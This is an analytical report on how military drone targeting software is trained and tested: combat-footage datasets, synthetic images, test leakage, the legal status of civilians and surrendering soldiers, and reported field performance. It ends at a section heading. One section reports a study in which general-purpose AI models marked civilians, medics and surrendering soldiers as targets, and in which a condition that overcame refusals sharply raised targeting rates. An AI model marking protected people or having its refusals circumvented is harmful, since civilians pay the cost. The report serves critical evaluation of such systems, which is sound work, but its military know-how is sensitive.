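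Small drones often stay on the ground in heavy rain, strong wind and thick fog, so their footage probably shows little of this weather. Pictures of civilians near military targets are also scarce, and developers sometimes leave people out on purpose. Liiv and colleagues, who trained detectors to find flying drones in thermal images, chose backgrounds with few people because they expected few civilians in a war zone. This does little harm when the target is a drone in the air, but the same choice would remove the bystanders that a drone attacking ground targets most needs to recognise.

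Someone also has to draw a box around each object and name it. At an assumed 30 seconds a picture, labelling 5 million pictures would take about 42,000 hours, or more than 20 years of full-time work for one person. According to StrategyPage's *Information Warfare* (2026), the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency hired the labelling company Enabled Intelligence in 2025 for $100 million a year over seven years. It is faster to have software draw the boxes first and people correct them, but people may then miss vehicles that the software missed.

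Training images also go out of date. C-UAS Hub, a website on defence against drones, relays a report that drone designs in Ukraine change every six weeks. Ground vehicles change too, when crews repaint them or weld on cages. Secrecy adds to the problem, because Ukraine releases data to British companies only after a delay (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*). A three-month delay, for example, would leave those companies about two drone designs behind.

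### What the combat-data programmes hold

The published figures on these collections come from their owners or operators, and no independent count seems to exist. The largest figure comes from OCHI, a non-profit Ukrainian system that gathers video from more than 15,000 drone crews. Its founder told The Japan Times (2024) that it had collected 2 million hours of raw video since 2022.

Ukraine's Avengers Labs offers labelled images, which are much more useful for training than unlabelled ones. It has 5 million labelled frames, most of them from DELTA, the armed forces' battle-management system, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. The ministry lists labels for tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and aerial targets such as Shahed drones. It mentions no civilian labels, but the announcement is short and may not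 list every label.

Five million frames would make about 46 hours of continuous video at 30 frames a second. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government-backed outlet, says the data come from "tens of thousands" of combat flights, which is roughly 50 to 500 frames per flight. Frames from one flight tend to show the same vehicles, ground and light, so the number of flights is a better guide to variety than the number of frames.

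The ministry describes two common uses for models trained on these frames. One is lock-on. In the other, an unmanned system enters an assigned area, finds a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". That could mean autonomous engagement, if the mission logic permits it.

In September 2026 Ukraine opened Avengers Labs to Britain, whose defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for it. Livingstone reports that the companies work inside a secure system and can't download the data. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Britain was considering using the data for decision support and target identification.

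The Brave1 Dataroom is a separate platform built on software from the US company Palantir. It first held visible and thermal pictures of aerial targets, including Shaheds, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*. By June 2026 more than 100 Ukrainian companies had access. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* adds that the pictures cover different weather, times of day and sensors, but gives no number for any of these. A company could use the pictures to train an interceptor drone, but pictures of Shaheds are little help in teaching a drone to tell a military truck from a civilian one.

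Enabled Intelligence sells access to labelled data. Its chief executive, Peter Kant, told DefenseScoop (2026) that a new collection contained more than half a million hours of labelled drone footage from Ukraine. UNITED24 Media reports that approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries can use it. At 30 frames a second, half a million hours is 54 billion frames, too many to draw boxes on by hand, so the labels presumably apply to selected frames or to whole clips, or come partly from software.

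Russia's defence ministry announced a similar service in October 2026 and said more than 40 organisations had joined. Sputnik's *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026), a state-media report, describes a store of processed footage from first-person-view drones and other multirotor and fixed-wing aircraft. The ministry did not say how much footage there is or which targets it shows.

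Sputnik's Chinese-language report *俄国防部：俄建成军用神经网络训练服务平台* (2026) adds that developers upload their results to the service, and that the ministry can train its own networks on them. The service checks that uploads are complete and follow a common labelling scheme. As described, these checks would not catch an image of a tractor labelled as a tank in the correct format.

### Footage chosen because the strike succeeded

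Combat video is a biased sample of what a drone's camera sees, because people tend to keep the parts that show an attack. UNITED24 Media says the Ukrainian videos show attacks on soldiers and vehicles, including a soldier jumping and a driver swerving to avoid a drone. According to Sputnik's Chinese report, the Russian store holds video of the results of drone use. Neither description explains how the frames were chosen, so the size of the bias is unknown.

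Suppose, as an invented example, that an area contains 600 enemy vehicles in the open and 400 under trees. Pilots find and hit 90% of those in the open but only 20% of those under trees, and the army keeps a video of every hit. The archive then shows 540 vehicles in the open and 80 under trees, so vehicles under trees make up 13% of those in the archive but 40% of those in the area.

Suppose a detector finds 90% of vehicles in the open and 30% of those under trees. Its recall would be 82% on a test drawn from the archive but 66% over the real area. Even if the developers measured correctly, they would overestimate recall in the real area, and a larger archive chosen in the same way would not correct the error.

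The archive can also contain wrong labels that nobody can correct. If a pilot mistakes an inflatable launcher for a real one and hits it, the video may go into the archive labelled as a real launcher. A detector trained on it would learn the pilot's mistake, and a test using the same labels would score that mistake as correct.

Objects that pilots looked at but did not attack may be missing too, such as farm lorries, wrecks and civilian cars. A detector needs these examples to learn what to ignore. Avengers Labs' data may have less of this problem than an archive of strikes, because DELTA handles more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and many of those flights presumably hit nothing. But the ministry doesn't say what share of the labelled frames comes from such flights.

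### Rendered and generated images

Synthetic images can show things that nobody has filmed, and there are two main ways to make them. The older way is to use graphics software to render a 3D model of a vehicle from many angles and distances, against different backgrounds. The software places the vehicle in each image, so it can automatically mark the vehicle's exact position with a box. This method requires an accurate 3D model, which can be difficult to make or buy for new or secret equipment.

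The newer method uses a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and removes it step by step to produce a picture that matches a written description. General-purpose diffusion models are trained on few military scenes, so they can generate a convincing armoured vehicle but often get the details of a specific type wrong. Fokkinga and colleagues therefore adapted one, FLUX, to each of their 15 vehicle types, using either 8 or 24 real photographs per type. They then generated 150 pictures of each type from new descriptions that varied the weather, surroundings and camouflage.

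Generated images do not come with bounding boxes marking the vehicles, so the researchers used Grounding DINO to draw a box around whatever looked most like a military vehicle. The same detector found almost nothing in the aerial test described earlier. Here the researchers judged that the boxes fitted well, which is plausible because the vehicles were large and close.

FLUX often failed to produce the requested camera angle and instead showed the target from the front or slightly to one side. For a second set of pictures, the researchers guided it with the outlines of rendered 3D models. This fixed the angle but brought back the need for a 3D model.

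The synthetic-to-real gap is the loss of accuracy when a model trained on artificial pictures is used on real ones. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026), a review by TNO and the Swedish Defence Research Agency, attributes the gap to differences in the objects, surroundings, sensors, backgrounds and layout of scenes. Artificial pictures also tend to vary less in fine texture. A detector may then learn to recognise a vehicle by a quirk of the graphics software that always appears with it, and miss the vehicle in real pictures, where the quirk is absent.

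### Synthetic, real and mixed training

Fokkinga and colleagues trained the detector RF-DETR on different mixtures of images and tested it on 449 real photographs. The table gives its mAP at an overlap threshold of 0.5, averaged over three training runs.

| Training pictures | 8 real photos per type | 24 real photos per type |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 0.629 | 0.831 |
| Generated only | 0.488 | 0.577 |
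| Real and generated | 0.709 | 0.859 |
| Real and rendered | 0.778 | 0.879 |
| Real, generated and rendered | 0.791 | 0.884 |
| Real, outline-guided and rendered | 0.827 | 0.893 |

A detector trained only on rendered images scored 0.266. Training only on generated images gave a higher score, but the generator had learned from the real photographs, and training directly on those photographs worked better than either. Mixing real photographs with synthetic images gave the best results in every case.

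The benefit of synthetic pictures shrank quickly as the number of real photographs grew. Adding generated pictures raised the score by 0.080 with 8 real photographs per type and by 0.028 with 24. The gain from rendered pictures fell from 0.149 to 0.048. With 24 real photographs, adding outline-guided pictures to a set that already had rendered ones raised the score by 0.014, about as much as scores varied between runs.

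Each real photograph also improved the score far more than each artificial one. Using 24 real photographs of each type instead of 8 raised the score from 0.629 to 0.831. Adding 300 artificial pictures of each type to the original 8 photographs raised it almost as much, to 0.827.

The test was easier than most drone work because most photographs were close-ups. The vehicles were simple to find, so the gains came mainly from identifying their type correctly. FLUX tends to draw vehicles close up and from the front, which suited these photographs but might be a handicap with views from above. All 15 classes were military, so the scores don't show whether synthetic images make a detector more likely to mistake a civilian lorry for a military truck.

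Liiv and colleagues ran a similar comparison with thermal pictures of flying drones. They made 20,000 artificial pictures, selected 100 real ones, and tested on 3,000 other real pictures. The table gives the strict mAP.

| Detector | Synthetic only | Real only | Synthetic, then real |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv13 nano | 0.409 | 0.567 | 0.610 |
| RF-DETR nano | 0.437 | 0.620 | 0.649 |
| RF-DETR large | 0.463 | 0.698 | 0.713 |
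| Faster R-CNN | 0.287 | 0.012 | 0.364 |

Training on 100 real pictures gave better results than training on 20,000 artificial ones for every detector except Faster R-CNN, which barely learned from so few pictures. Training on both worked best, but it raised the large RF-DETR's score by only 0.015 over real pictures alone. The researchers trained each detector once, so a difference that small could be due to chance.

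Much of the shortfall from training only on synthetic images came from imprecise placement of bounding boxes, which matters less on a drone. At an overlap threshold of 0.5, which accepts looser boxes, the large RF-DETR model scored 0.880 when trained only on synthetic images and 0.972 when trained only on real ones.

The 100 real pictures were also better than most sets of 100 would be. Liiv and colleagues picked them from 2,700 to cover as many different scenes as possible. The selection scored 27.6 on their measure of variety, compared with 20.8 for a random 100. A developer with 100 frames from one flight would probably get worse results.

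The benefit of synthetic images had largely faded at 24 real photographs per type in the TNO study, and at 100 real images for the strongest detector in the thermal study. Neither study tested larger amounts of real data to find where the benefit disappears. Vehicles that look tiny from above would probably need many more real examples than vehicles seen close up.

Variety in synthetic training images often matters more than realism. Hofmeijer and colleagues cite several studies that found this, and a German Aerospace Center experiment points the same way. In *Performance Optimization of YOLO-FEDER FusionNet for Robust Drone Detection*, Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch (2025) first trained YOLOv5l on synthetic images made to resemble their two test sets, one with mostly buildings behind the drones and one with mostly trees. The model missed 46% of drones in the buildings set and 75% in the trees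 set. After training on a much larger and more varied synthetic collection, with about 4% real images mixed in, it missed 24% and 38% respectively.

The experiment changed the synthetic images and added real ones at the same time, so it can't show how much each change contributed. When the images were cropped differently, the miss rate for targets in front of trees fell only from 47% to 44%.

The training images also need the right kind of variety. Liiv and colleagues' synthetic images were over three times as varied as the real test images by their measure, but nearly all of that variety came from the backgrounds. The synthetic drones looked like evenly glowing silhouettes, while drones in the real images showed hot motors, cooler arms and sensor noise. The synthetic images also lacked the abrupt changes in brightness that occur when a real thermal camera adjusts its contrast.

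Sets of real images also differ from one another. On one measure of brightness, the real training images, mostly from other collections, differed from the test images almost two thirds as much as the synthetic ones did.

### Cases that more data leaves out

Collecting ten times as much footage of tanks in summer fields adds no examples of tanks in snow. It makes a detector better in conditions it already handles fairly well, which raises the average score and can hide a lack of progress in other conditions.

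Even a very large collection contains few examples of rare cases. Something that occurs on one flight in 10,000 would appear about three times in 30,000 flights, which is too few to learn from and far too few to measure an error rate. But an army flying 5,000 missions a day would encounter it every two days on average.

Extra training data can make a gap in recognition worse. In Shaya's radar experiment, adding images of some vehicle types from a new angle made the network worse at recognising other types from that angle.

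Developers can use synthetic images to fill a known gap in their training data. Snel and colleagues inserted generated vehicles into drone images to add examples of the scarcest classes, which improved detection, according to Hofmeijer and colleagues. Developers can also add objects they want the detector to reject. Liiv and colleagues added 19,875 colour photographs of birds to their synthetic training images. This raised the strict mAP of every detector for which they give full results, but it also made all four sizes of RF-DETR miss more drones. The large version's recall fell from 80% to 73%. The test images contained no birds, so the study can't show whether the detectors became less likely to mistake a bird for a drone.

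Developers can use synthetic images to fill a gap in the training data only if they have thought of that gap. Hofmeijer and colleagues warn that wider coverage in training doesn't guarantee coverage of the conditions in use, some of which nobody can predict. They also suggest that it may be impossible to completely close the gap between synthetic and real images. Checking whether the added images helped is also hard, because a case missing from the real training images is usually missing from the real test images too. Developers can test on synthetic images instead, but the results are only as reliable as the simulation.

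### Test pictures that leak from training footage

Neighbouring frames of a video are almost identical. If developers shuffle all their frames and set aside 20% for testing, the chance that both neighbours of a test frame are also in the test set is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, so 96% of test frames have a near-copy in the training set. A detector can then score well by memorising a particular truck in a particular field, and its score gives little idea of how well it would recognise a different truck elsewhere.

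Assigning each flight entirely to either the training set or the test set stops its near-identical frames from appearing in both. This isn't always enough, because several drones may film the same vehicle on the same afternoon or return to the same village all week. A stricter test uses places and dates that are absent from training. Liiv and colleagues separated their sources in this way. When training and test pictures came from the same recording project, the test pictures showed a different location and a drone model that was absent from that project's training pictures.

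Leakage is harder to rule out with models pretrained on huge image collections. TNO's test photographs come from the web, and some may have been in the collections used to train FLUX or the main part of RF-DETR.

Outsiders usually can't check whether a system trained on combat video was tested on footage from separate flights. Ukraine's defence ministry reports that a system trained on Avengers data detects 70% of enemy targets, but it doesn't say in its announcement whether the test flights were separate from the training flights.

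## Whether a camera can tell civilians, fighters and surrendering people apart

A detector trained on combat video can learn what soldiers look like. But whether an army may attack a person depends on that person's legal status at that moment, and much of what determines that status is not visible to a camera.

### What the law asks about a person

The main rules are in *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Members of the armed forces, other than medical personnel and chaplains, are combatants, and the enemy may normally attack them. Almost everyone else is a civilian. Under Article 50, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian.

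Article 51(3) protects civilians "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". The treaty doesn't define taking a direct part, so the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published a non-binding interpretation in 2009. Under that interpretation, an act must meet three tests. First, it must be likely to harm one side's military operations, or to kill or injure protected people or destroy protected property. Second, it must cause that harm directly. Third, its purpose must be to help one side in the conflict at the other's expense. Shooting at soldiers to help the enemy meets all three. Working in a weapons factory fails the second, and shooting at police during a bank robbery fails the third.

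Article 41 protects anyone who is hors de combat, or out of the fight. This covers people in the enemy's power, people who clearly express an intention to surrender, and people too wounded or sick to defend themselves. They lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. The rule applies if the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, a person's condition.

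A person's status can also change quickly. A soldier knocked unconscious by a blast gains protection from attack at once. A civilian who has fired on troops regains it after hiding the weapon and returning to ordinary life, though the walk home still counts as part of the attack. The ICRC writes of people who act as "farmers by day and fighters by night". In a civil war, members of an armed group whose lasting role is to fight can lose protection even between attacks.

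### What a picture shows and what it leaves out

Some kinds of status have visible signs, but none of the signs settles the matter alone.

| Status | What a camera might show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the armed forces | Uniform, military weapon | Membership, when the person wears ordinary clothes |
| Civilian taking a direct part in hostilities | Firing, laying a mine | The purpose of a less obvious act |
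| Medical personnel | Red cross or red crescent | Status, when the emblem is missing or false |
| Surrendering soldier | Raised hands, white flag, dropped weapon | Whether the surrender is genuine |
| Wounded soldier | Lying still, visible injury | Whether the soldier can still fight |

According to the ICRC, a civilian contractor who defends a military site against enemy troops takes a direct part in hostilities, but one who protects it against thieves does not. A guard at the gate of a fuel depot would have the same rifle and clothes in both cases. The ICRC also says that civilians keep their protection when they use necessary and proportionate force against soldiers who are looting or committing murder.

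People can also be hard to classify when no weapon is visible. A soldier lying still in a field may be unconscious or waiting to shoot. A lorry driver may be carrying a bomb without knowing it, and the ICRC considers such a driver still protected. People blocking a road may be refugees, or they may be delaying one army to help the other withdraw. Article 42 prohibits attacks on a pilot parachuting from a stricken aircraft, but it does not protect paratroopers during their descent.

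Better software can't tell soldiers from civilians if they look the same in the images. Suppose 100 people are crossing fields, each carrying something long and thin. Seventy are soldiers with rifles and 30 are farmers with tools, but they look alike from the drone's distance, so the software must classify them all the same way. If it labels them all as soldiers, its precision is 70%. Raising the confidence threshold can't improve that, because the software will still label either all of them as soldiers or none.

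Video helps because it can show someone putting a rifle down. Surroundings help too, since a person in a trench is more likely to be a soldier than a person in a farmyard. But a network that relies on the trench will probably also label a medic in it as a soldier. The radar experiment in which a network identified vehicles from the ground around them shows how heavily a network can rely on surroundings.

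A detector's list of labels can also cause errors. Ukraine's defence ministry mentions only one label for people, "infantry", when describing its Avengers Labs data. A detector with no other label for people could not mark a soldier as wounded. If it drew a box around an unconscious soldier, an ordinary benchmark would count that as a correct detection, even though attacking the soldier would be unlawful.

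### How close a drone has to come

A person 500 m from the wide daylight camera described earlier fills no more than a pixel or two, and most signs of status are smaller than a person. The table gives estimates of how close that camera (1,280 pixels across a 90-degree view) must be for a sign to span 8 pixels, Johnson's original threshold for recognising an object's class. The sizes of the signs are assumed. The last column gives the time left before a drone flying at 30 km/h reaches the person or vehicle.

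| Sign | Assumed width | Distance for 8 pixels | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross on a vehicle roof | 1 m | 80 m | 9.6 seconds |
| White flag | 60 cm | 48 m | 5.8 seconds |
| Outline of a standing person | 50 cm | 40 m | 4.8 seconds |
| Red cross on an armband | 10 cm | 8 m | 1 second |

A daylight camera with the same field of view as the thermal camera described earlier would capture the same detail from about 2.3 times as far away. It would still have to be within 19 m to make out the armband, and many attack drones fly much faster than 30 km/h. A drone that hovers and looks before it commits to an attack has far more time than one already diving.

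Weapons are hard to see because they are thin. At 100 m, a rifle 90 cm long and 5 cm thick would be about 6 pixels long but only a third of a pixel thick in the wide camera's picture, so the background would supply two thirds of the light in those pixels. A hoe handle would leave a similar faint line. Even a detector that found every rifle would miss some lawful targets, and it would also pick out people who are not lawful targets, such as guards and police officers who carry rifles.

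Recognising raised hands depends as much on the camera's angle as on its distance. Raised hands greatly change a person's outline when seen from the side, but from directly overhead, arms held straight up cover roughly the same patch of ground as the head and shoulders, so the best-known sign of surrender nearly disappears. A slanted view makes the arms visible again, but it puts the camera farther from the person if the drone stays at the same height.

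Additional Protocol I requires combatants to distinguish themselves from civilians when they attack or prepare to attack, but it also lists camouflage as a lawful ruse. The uniform that marks a soldier is therefore often designed to be hard to see. A drone has to find a person before it can examine their clothing, and in the Dutch camouflage experiment, irregular blotches lowered a detector's confidence that it had found a person.

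Protected emblems should be the easiest sign for software to recognise, because their design is fixed and public. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* argues that targeting algorithms fail to recognise them and that armies could feasibly correct this. By day, software could realistically look for a large cross on a vehicle roof. But thermal cameras miss most painted markings, and medics without a visible emblem are still protected, so a drone that holds fire when it detects an emblem still could not treat a missing one as a reason to attack.

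Ordinary detection scores are weak evidence that a detector can recognise any of these signs. In the search-and-rescue tests described earlier, a person counted as found whatever they were doing, so the results don't show that a detector could tell an injured person from someone resting or taking cover.

To test whether a camera can tell these groups apart, researchers would have to film people in different clothes and poses, with different objects, from several heights. They would also have to count fighters labelled as protected people separately from protected people labelled as fighters. A single accuracy figure could look excellent simply because few people in the test were surrendering.

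### General AI models asked to mark targets

In November 2026, Vals AI, an American company that evaluates AI models, tested how large general-purpose models respond to pictures of this kind. *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), by Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov, describes the 3D scene they built of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with trenches, villages, armoured vehicles, soldiers, civilians, journalists, ambulances and medics. They placed almost 200 camera views in it to imitate those of attack drones, bombers and observation drones, and asked models to mark targets. Most of the drone pictures were computer-generated, though Militarnyi's *AI Against the Rules of War* (2026) notes that some tests used real combat footage.

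The 14 models came from eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. Jaff and Ozerov report that models often marked civilians, ambulances, and soldiers who were surrendering or incapacitated. These models have a general knowledge of the world that a compact detector lacks, but it was evidently not enough for them to exclude protected people.

In a second exercise, models surveyed the battlefield through an observation drone and reported whether people were visible. A simulated strike followed each positive report, and the model then received a picture of the result. Most models carried on after being shown casualties. In two of the published examples, models reported a person below when the picture showed people lying on the ground after a strike. These reports correctly answered whether anyone was visible, but a weapon that treated every such report as a target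 would attack wounded people whom its detector had correctly recognised as people.

The study's headline figures are harder to interpret because they depend on both how often a model refuses and how well it recognises targets. According to Militarnyi, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 71% of its responses to the drone pictures, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 6%. Terrill (2026) reports in *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* that about half the models identified targets immediately when asked. In a condition that overcame most refusals, GPT-6 Astra's rate rose from 6% to 92%, and its ability to recognise a soldier can't have improved that much between two requests. The marks in a response may also be all correct, all wrong or a mix of the two.

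A rate calculated over all requests can mislead because it combines how often a model answers with how often it marks civilians when it does. Suppose model A always answers and marks 20% of the civilians it sees, while model B answers only one request in ten and marks 60% of the civilians when it answers. Over all requests, A marks 20% of civilians and B marks 6%. B looks more than three times as safe, although it is three times as likely to mark a civilian when it answers.

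The same difficulty affects the study's third exercise, which used real satellite pictures of Minab in Iran, where a school stands beside a military complex. An American strike on the school in February 2026 killed more than 150 civilians, most of them children. EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69% of 32 trials, give or take about 16 percentage points. Three OpenAI models never marked it in the ordinary condition but did so in 28 to 41% of trials in the condition that overcame refusals. They probably scored zero in the ordinary condition at least partly because they declined the task, though the second condition may also have changed what they counted as a target.

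Newer models were sometimes less reluctant. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, marked something in 6% of the satellite trials, compared with 92% for Opus 5.5. NEWSru.co.il (2026), an Israeli news site, points out that these figures measure how readily a model names a target, not how often it chose civilian objects.

Vals AI says it did not specifically evaluate targeting accuracy or compliance with the law of armed conflict, and it did not ask the models to decide on strikes. These models are also not the software that runs on a small drone. According to EconoTimes, Vals AI considered them impractical for live targeting. The study is good evidence that such models will mark protected people, but it doesn't provide an error rate for any weapon.

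The results could still affect small drones through their training data. Vals AI warns that someone could use general models to label large amounts of battlefield footage, then train a targeting system on the labels. If the labelling model marked medics as targets, a compact detector could learn to do the same, just as it could learn a pilot's mistake from combat video. Shoker and Dorsey say in *Testing the Limits* that the safety tests AI companies run before selling a model don't cover international law or military decision support, so developers can't assume that anyone has checked for such errors.

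### Sparrow's argument about surrender

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, treats recognising surrender as a hard problem for robots. The robot has to notice the gesture in a confused scene and understand what it means there, since a person may raise both arms to surrender, to wave to a comrade or to climb out of a trench. Some surrenders are also false. Additional Protocol I forbids pretending to surrender in order to kill or capture an enemy, which is a form of perfidy, but a drone can't assume that nobody will try it.

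In Sparrow's view, an army could ethically use an autonomous weapon that can't recognise surrender if its targets had little time to surrender between launch and impact. An artillery shell can't respond to a white flag either. Weapons with a high degree of autonomy, or a long time between release and impact, are likely to remain controversial until they can recognise surrender reliably.

On this argument, how an army uses a drone matters as much as its software. A drone that flies 500 m to a position at 30 km/h arrives in a minute, so few people on the ground would have time to see it and surrender. If a drone searches an area for half an hour, soldiers could hear it, put down their weapons and stand with their hands up for several minutes before it selected one of them as a target. Armies most want autonomous recognition for this second kind of drone, because jamming may cut its link to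 the operator long before it finds anything.

### A signal that machines can recognise

One option is to agree on a surrender signal simple enough for a machine to recognise. Other kinds of warfare already have such signals. *Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law* cites waggling the wings while opening the cockpit as the accepted sign for an aircraft crew, and lowering the flag as the traditional sign for a ship. An army could announce that a large coloured panel or a particular movement means surrender, and train its detectors on thousands of examples. Recognising one agreed signal would be far easier for software than interpreting every way in which a frightened person might give up.

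Ukraine has already organised a procedure for surrendering to drones. *The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* (Articles of War, 2023) describes "I Want to Live", a Ukrainian project that invited Russian soldiers to surrender to drones. DroneXL (2026), drawing on an essay by General Mingus and Lieutenant Colonel Harris for West Point's Modern War Institute, describes an operation in the Kharkiv region in which Russian troops surrendered to machines without any Ukrainian soldier entering the area. DroneXL reports that such surrenders go back to at least the middle of 2023.

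These cases show that a soldier can communicate surrender through a camera. They are weaker evidence that a drone could recognise surrender on its own, because a person watches the video from a remotely piloted drone, understands the gesture and decides to hold fire. Published cases also can't show how often surrender attempts succeed, because successful ones make good publicity and an attempt that a drone misses may leave no witness.

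Surrender also takes time. DCAF, a Geneva centre that works on security governance, divides it into an attempt, a period of processing and completion. A soldier who surrenders to a drone may have to walk a long way to enemy lines. If a second drone arrives during the walk, its camera shows someone in uniform crossing open ground, perhaps with lowered hands. Nothing in that picture shows that the person has surrendered, so the information has to come from the first drone or its crew, and jamming may block the message.

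A special signal would also leave out soldiers who have never heard of it and anyone who is unconscious. Article 41 protects anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, and it doesn't let the attacker choose a single permitted method. A machine-readable signal would therefore be useful as an extra reason to hold fire, but it would be dangerous for developers to take its absence to mean that a soldier was still fighting.

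### Attacking only objects

Another reply is to let autonomous weapons attack only military objects, such as tanks and radars, and not people. This removes the hardest judgements. A tank is easier to tell from civilian vehicles than a soldier in ordinary clothes is from civilians, and its crew don't become civilians when they go home. Software would still have to reject tractors and decoys, but it would no longer have to infer a person's intentions.

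A weapon that targets only vehicles still has to detect people. A crew may climb out of a damaged tank and stand beside it with their hands up, or a medic may be treating someone behind it. These people are much smaller than the tank, and the weather tests suggest that the weapon could easily find the vehicle and miss them. A crew that wants to surrender from inside also has to signal this, perhaps by opening the hatches and waving a cloth, which a detector trained only to find tanks would miss.

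The restriction is therefore most convincing where people are unlikely to be nearby, or where the target is an uncrewed object such as an attack drone in flight. It is less convincing for trucks, which soldiers, aid workers and farmers all use. The restriction would also rule out targeting infantry, which some armies want drones to do. Ukraine's training data, for example, includes infantry.

### Human error as the comparison

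Supporters of autonomous weapons also say that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who doesn't exist. In *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco and Heller compare how well autonomous weapons and human soldiers can comply with the law. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) addresses the objection that such weapons can't read the subtle cues that separate civilians, fighters and people trying to surrender. It accepts that the weapons have limitations but presents them as a step towards less brutal warfare.

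There are many examples of human error. On 29 August 2021, American forces destroyed a white Toyota near Kabul airport because they believed it carried a bomb for Islamic State. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children, and the car had no connection to terrorism, as *Above the law* (2023) recounts. According to Just Security, the driver was an aid worker who had loaded water jugs into the car. A clear emblem does not guarantee safety when people are in charge, either. In April 2024, Israeli forces struck a visibly marked convoy of the charity World Central Kitchen.

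The Kabul strike is a strong argument against assuming that a human decision is safe in itself, but a weaker one for handing the decision to software. The jugs were ambiguous on video, and a detector would have received the same kind of picture. Software doesn't get tired or frightened, and an expendable drone doesn't need to shoot first to protect itself, but these advantages help only when the picture contains enough information to identify what it shows.

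A fair comparison would give people and software the same video and the same time, then count how many protected people each marked as targets. The result could depend on the time allowed. Shoker and Dorsey cite reports that some Israeli soldiers had 20 seconds to check a target that software had proposed, and they argue that tests should cover the model, operators and pace of work together. Software that did better than a person with 20 seconds might still do worse than a person with ten minutes and a radio. The number of drones running the same model also matters, because a fault in the model could recur on all of them, while a crew's misreading affects the strikes that crew carries out.

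## Performance reported from military trials and the war in Ukraine

Armies, ministries and drone makers publish figures for systems in use, but they seldom say exactly what they counted. Many describe drones reaching an object a pilot chose, and others come from software running on a server. Only a few figures concern recognition on the drone itself, and none of those gives the share of strikes that hit the wrong thing.

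### How much of the fielded software recognises targets

By August 2026 Ukrainian forces were using more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision to strike targets, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons*. More than 200 Ukrainian companies make drones with such software, and the state's online weapons market offers 46 products. The totals cover picture stabilisation and automatic guidance over the last stretch of a flight as well as target recognition, so they don't show how many drones can recognise targets. The ministry says a human operator makes the final decision on every target.

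In September 2026 InternetUA, a Ukrainian technology site, relayed a Financial Times report that some Ukrainian drones can recognise dozens of categories of military object, within limits the operator sets before launch. Ukraine also says that strikes using AI rose tenfold during 2026, but that figure does not measure how often the software is right.

Most fielded drones still need a pilot to find the target. On the Kolibri, a Ukrainian attack drone with one of the newer guidance modules, a person finds the target and commits to the strike, and the drone flies only the final approach on its own (DroneXL, 2026). According to Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine*, from July 2026, cheap attack drones usually can't search for targets because their cameras are too crude and their flights too short. More expensive scout drones do the searching.

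The main reported exception is a Russian drone that, according to the Institute for the Study of War, selects and strikes targets without an operator's approval. In May 2025 Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 of these a day, in groups of two to six. Nobody has published what the drones hit, though that many flights would be enough to measure an error rate. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, which draws on more than a dozen interviews, concludes that no weapon yet does the whole job without a pilot.

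### Avengers and its 70% detection rate

The best-known Ukrainian figure is for Avengers, the defence ministry's recognition software. The ministry says Avengers detects 70% of the enemy equipment shown in video streams and takes 2.2 seconds to detect one item. The software analyses video that drones send to Vezha, the ministry's streaming system, rather than running on the drones, so it can use far larger computers than a drone could carry. A detector compact enough to run on a drone would probably find less if trained on the same footage, and Avengers can't help a drone whose link is jammed.

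The 70% is recall, the share of enemy vehicles that Avengers finds. The ministry does not report precision, the share of marked objects that are enemy vehicles. If the video showed 1,000 enemy vehicles, Avengers would find 700, but it might also wrongly mark 50 other objects (93% precision) or 700 (50% precision). Either precision could be acceptable if an analyst checks each mark, but neither would be acceptable for an autonomous weapon.

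The figure also depends on the footage. CSIS describes a test set that the Avengers team keeps separate from its training data, with tanks in unusual colours, under anti-drone nets and hidden in bushes. A 70% detection rate would be impressive on this set but not on tanks in open fields. The ministry doesn't say whether the figure comes from this set. UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?* traces the figure to a 2025 ministry statement. The ministry repeated it unchanged in 2026, so the figure may describe an earlier version of the software.

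People who use recognition software at the front give lower estimates. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times in March 2026 that automatic targeting captures "less than half" of targets because they are camouflaged. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests, drones with AI regularly failed to detect targets that sharp-eyed pilots could see. The software missed many targets even though its developers had plenty of footage of Russian tanks in fields to train on.

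These accounts don't necessarily contradict the ministry. Matviyuk also says that automatic targeting works well in large offensives, when the targets are not camouflaged, so a recall of 70% on one set of vehicles and under 50% on another could both be correct. His estimate deserves some weight because he sells semi-autonomous drones and has no obvious reason to understate their performance. But he gave it in an interview, without a count to support it.

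Lancelot Systems, a German company that works with Ukraine, claims a higher figure. Its founder, Merlin Hipp, told Euromaidan Press that the company's model identifies Russian targets with over 80% certainty. In his demonstration, a percentage appeared above each vehicle, reaching 90% for some near the camera and falling for those farther away. These numbers look like confidence scores rather than measured accuracy.

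### ZIR and the distance at which drones recognise targets

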